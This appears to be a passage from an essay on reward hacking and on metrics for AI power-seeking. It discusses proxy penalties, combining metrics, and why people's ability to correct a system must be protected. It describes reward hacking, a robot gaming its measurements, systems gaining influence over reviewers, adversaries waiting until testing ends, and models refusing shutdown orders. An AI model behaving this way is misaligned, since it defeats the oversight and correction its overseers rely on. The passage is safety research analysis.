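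The pandemic test most closely resembles a power metric that omits a kind of power, because its proxy left out the political damage some decisions cause. The χ² penalty prevented the harm that unpenalised optimisation caused, but it improved on the trusted policy by only about 11 percent as much as training on the true reward did. In the traffic and insulin tests, the figure was about 85 percent.

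These results are for the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward among those the researchers tried. Designers who can't observe true reward can't choose the weight this way. The theory suggests a weight based on r, but estimating r also requires some measurements of true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this definition, and *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) develops the approach further by restricting changes to a model's parameters to directions learned from a trusted training run.

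AI systems that behave similarly don't always have similar influence. Suppose a chatbot gives exactly the same answers as a trusted version but serves 100 million people instead of 1,000. Comparing individual conversations would show no difference between the two, but the chatbot with more users may have far more influence on public opinion.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out another weakness of all the methods of optimising less, which is that they do not make an unreliable reward signal reliable. For example, a penalty on money still gives a system no reason to avoid gaining influence, even if the penalty is only mildly optimised.

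### Combining several metrics

Designers can also require a system to do well on each of several metrics. Neth notes that machine-learning researchers already combine proxies in this way. Using several metrics can reveal problems that a single one would hide. In *SysAdmin*, for example, the model with the highest rate of power-seeking rarely refused orders to stop, so either score alone would have been misleading.

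Using several metrics helps most when their errors are independent. If five metrics each have a 30 percent chance of missing a certain kind of power, and their errors are independent, all five will miss it only about 0.2 percent of the time. But if all five use the same activity logs, and the logs have a 30 percent chance of omitting that kind of power, all five will miss it 30 percent of the time.

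When all the metrics omit the same attribute, optimisation makes the omission worse. The average of five metrics is itself a metric that depends only on the attributes at least one of them counts, so Theorem 1 applies to it just as it applies to a single proxy. Using the lowest of the five scores doesn't help either, because a system can still lower an attribute that none of the metrics counts and use the freed resource to raise all five scores slightly.

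Neth concludes that a set of proxies doesn't fully solve the problem. Adding one metric from a different kind of source, such as interviews with the people who use a system, is probably more useful than adding several more that count its transactions. Even then, all the metrics could miss gradual dependence if the people interviewed haven't noticed it.

### When people lose the ability to make repairs

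People can usually replace a bad proxy. A university that rewards publications may get many poor papers, but it can still change the rule next year. But if a power metric omits influence over measurement, correction or shutdown, optimisation can remove people's ability to fix the mistake.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recognise that their reviews depend on people being able to adjust the system's proxy. They write that the system must not hinder this ability, but their theorems assume the ability instead of protecting it. Designers who follow Theorem 3 could even neglect it, because they would count the attributes that matter most at the moment, and the ability to correct a system may seem unimportant while the system is working well. True utility could then rise after every review while people gradually lost the ability to hold another one. To avoid this, designers would have to value the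 ability for its future use.

The open-ended task shows how little time there can be for repair. Suppose the system again gains one unit of influence a day, and the reviewers do whatever it advises once it has 15 units. True utility is 4.55 at the first weekly review and 4.2 at the second, a decline that reviewers could easily overlook. By the third review, it is about −1, and the problem is obvious. But the system now has 21 units of influence, so the reviewers follow its advice instead of acting on the problem.

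A system may also affect the measurements. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato-watering test, the proxy gave a robot extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered. Without a penalty, the robot watered fewer tomatoes than the trusted policy. A person who saw only what the robot saw would have had no reason to stop it. Likewise, a person who relied on users' reports would have no reason to stop a system that had persuaded those users to say they were still in control.

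Small-scale trials may not reveal such problems. *Embedded Agency* notes that cases in which an adversary deliberately exploits a proxy are especially hard to observe under weak optimisation. An adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over, and if it arises from the system's own optimisation, it may not exist until that optimisation is powerful. A designer who increases optimisation slowly and watches for a decline might therefore see none until people may no longer be able to stop the system.

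There is some evidence that language models resist shutdown or correction. Neth cites work from 2025 on shutdown resistance but notes that it is unclear how much of this behaviour is role-play. If a model is playing a role suggested by a contrived scenario, its behaviour may be a poor guide to what it would do in ordinary use. In *SysAdmin*, from 2026, some models treated the orders to stop as attempted tricks, which is another possible explanation for the refusals.

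None of this shows that current models try to keep power over the long term, but a model's refusal to shut down can keep a system running just as effectively even if the model is only role-playing.

Neth thinks making AI systems accept shutdown is arguably easier than finding the best proxy for every state of the world. If so, designers with limited resources should protect people's ability to correct a system before they try to measure every other kind of power. To correct a system, reviewers need a working off-switch, measurements the system can't alter, and enough independence from its advice to act on those measurements.
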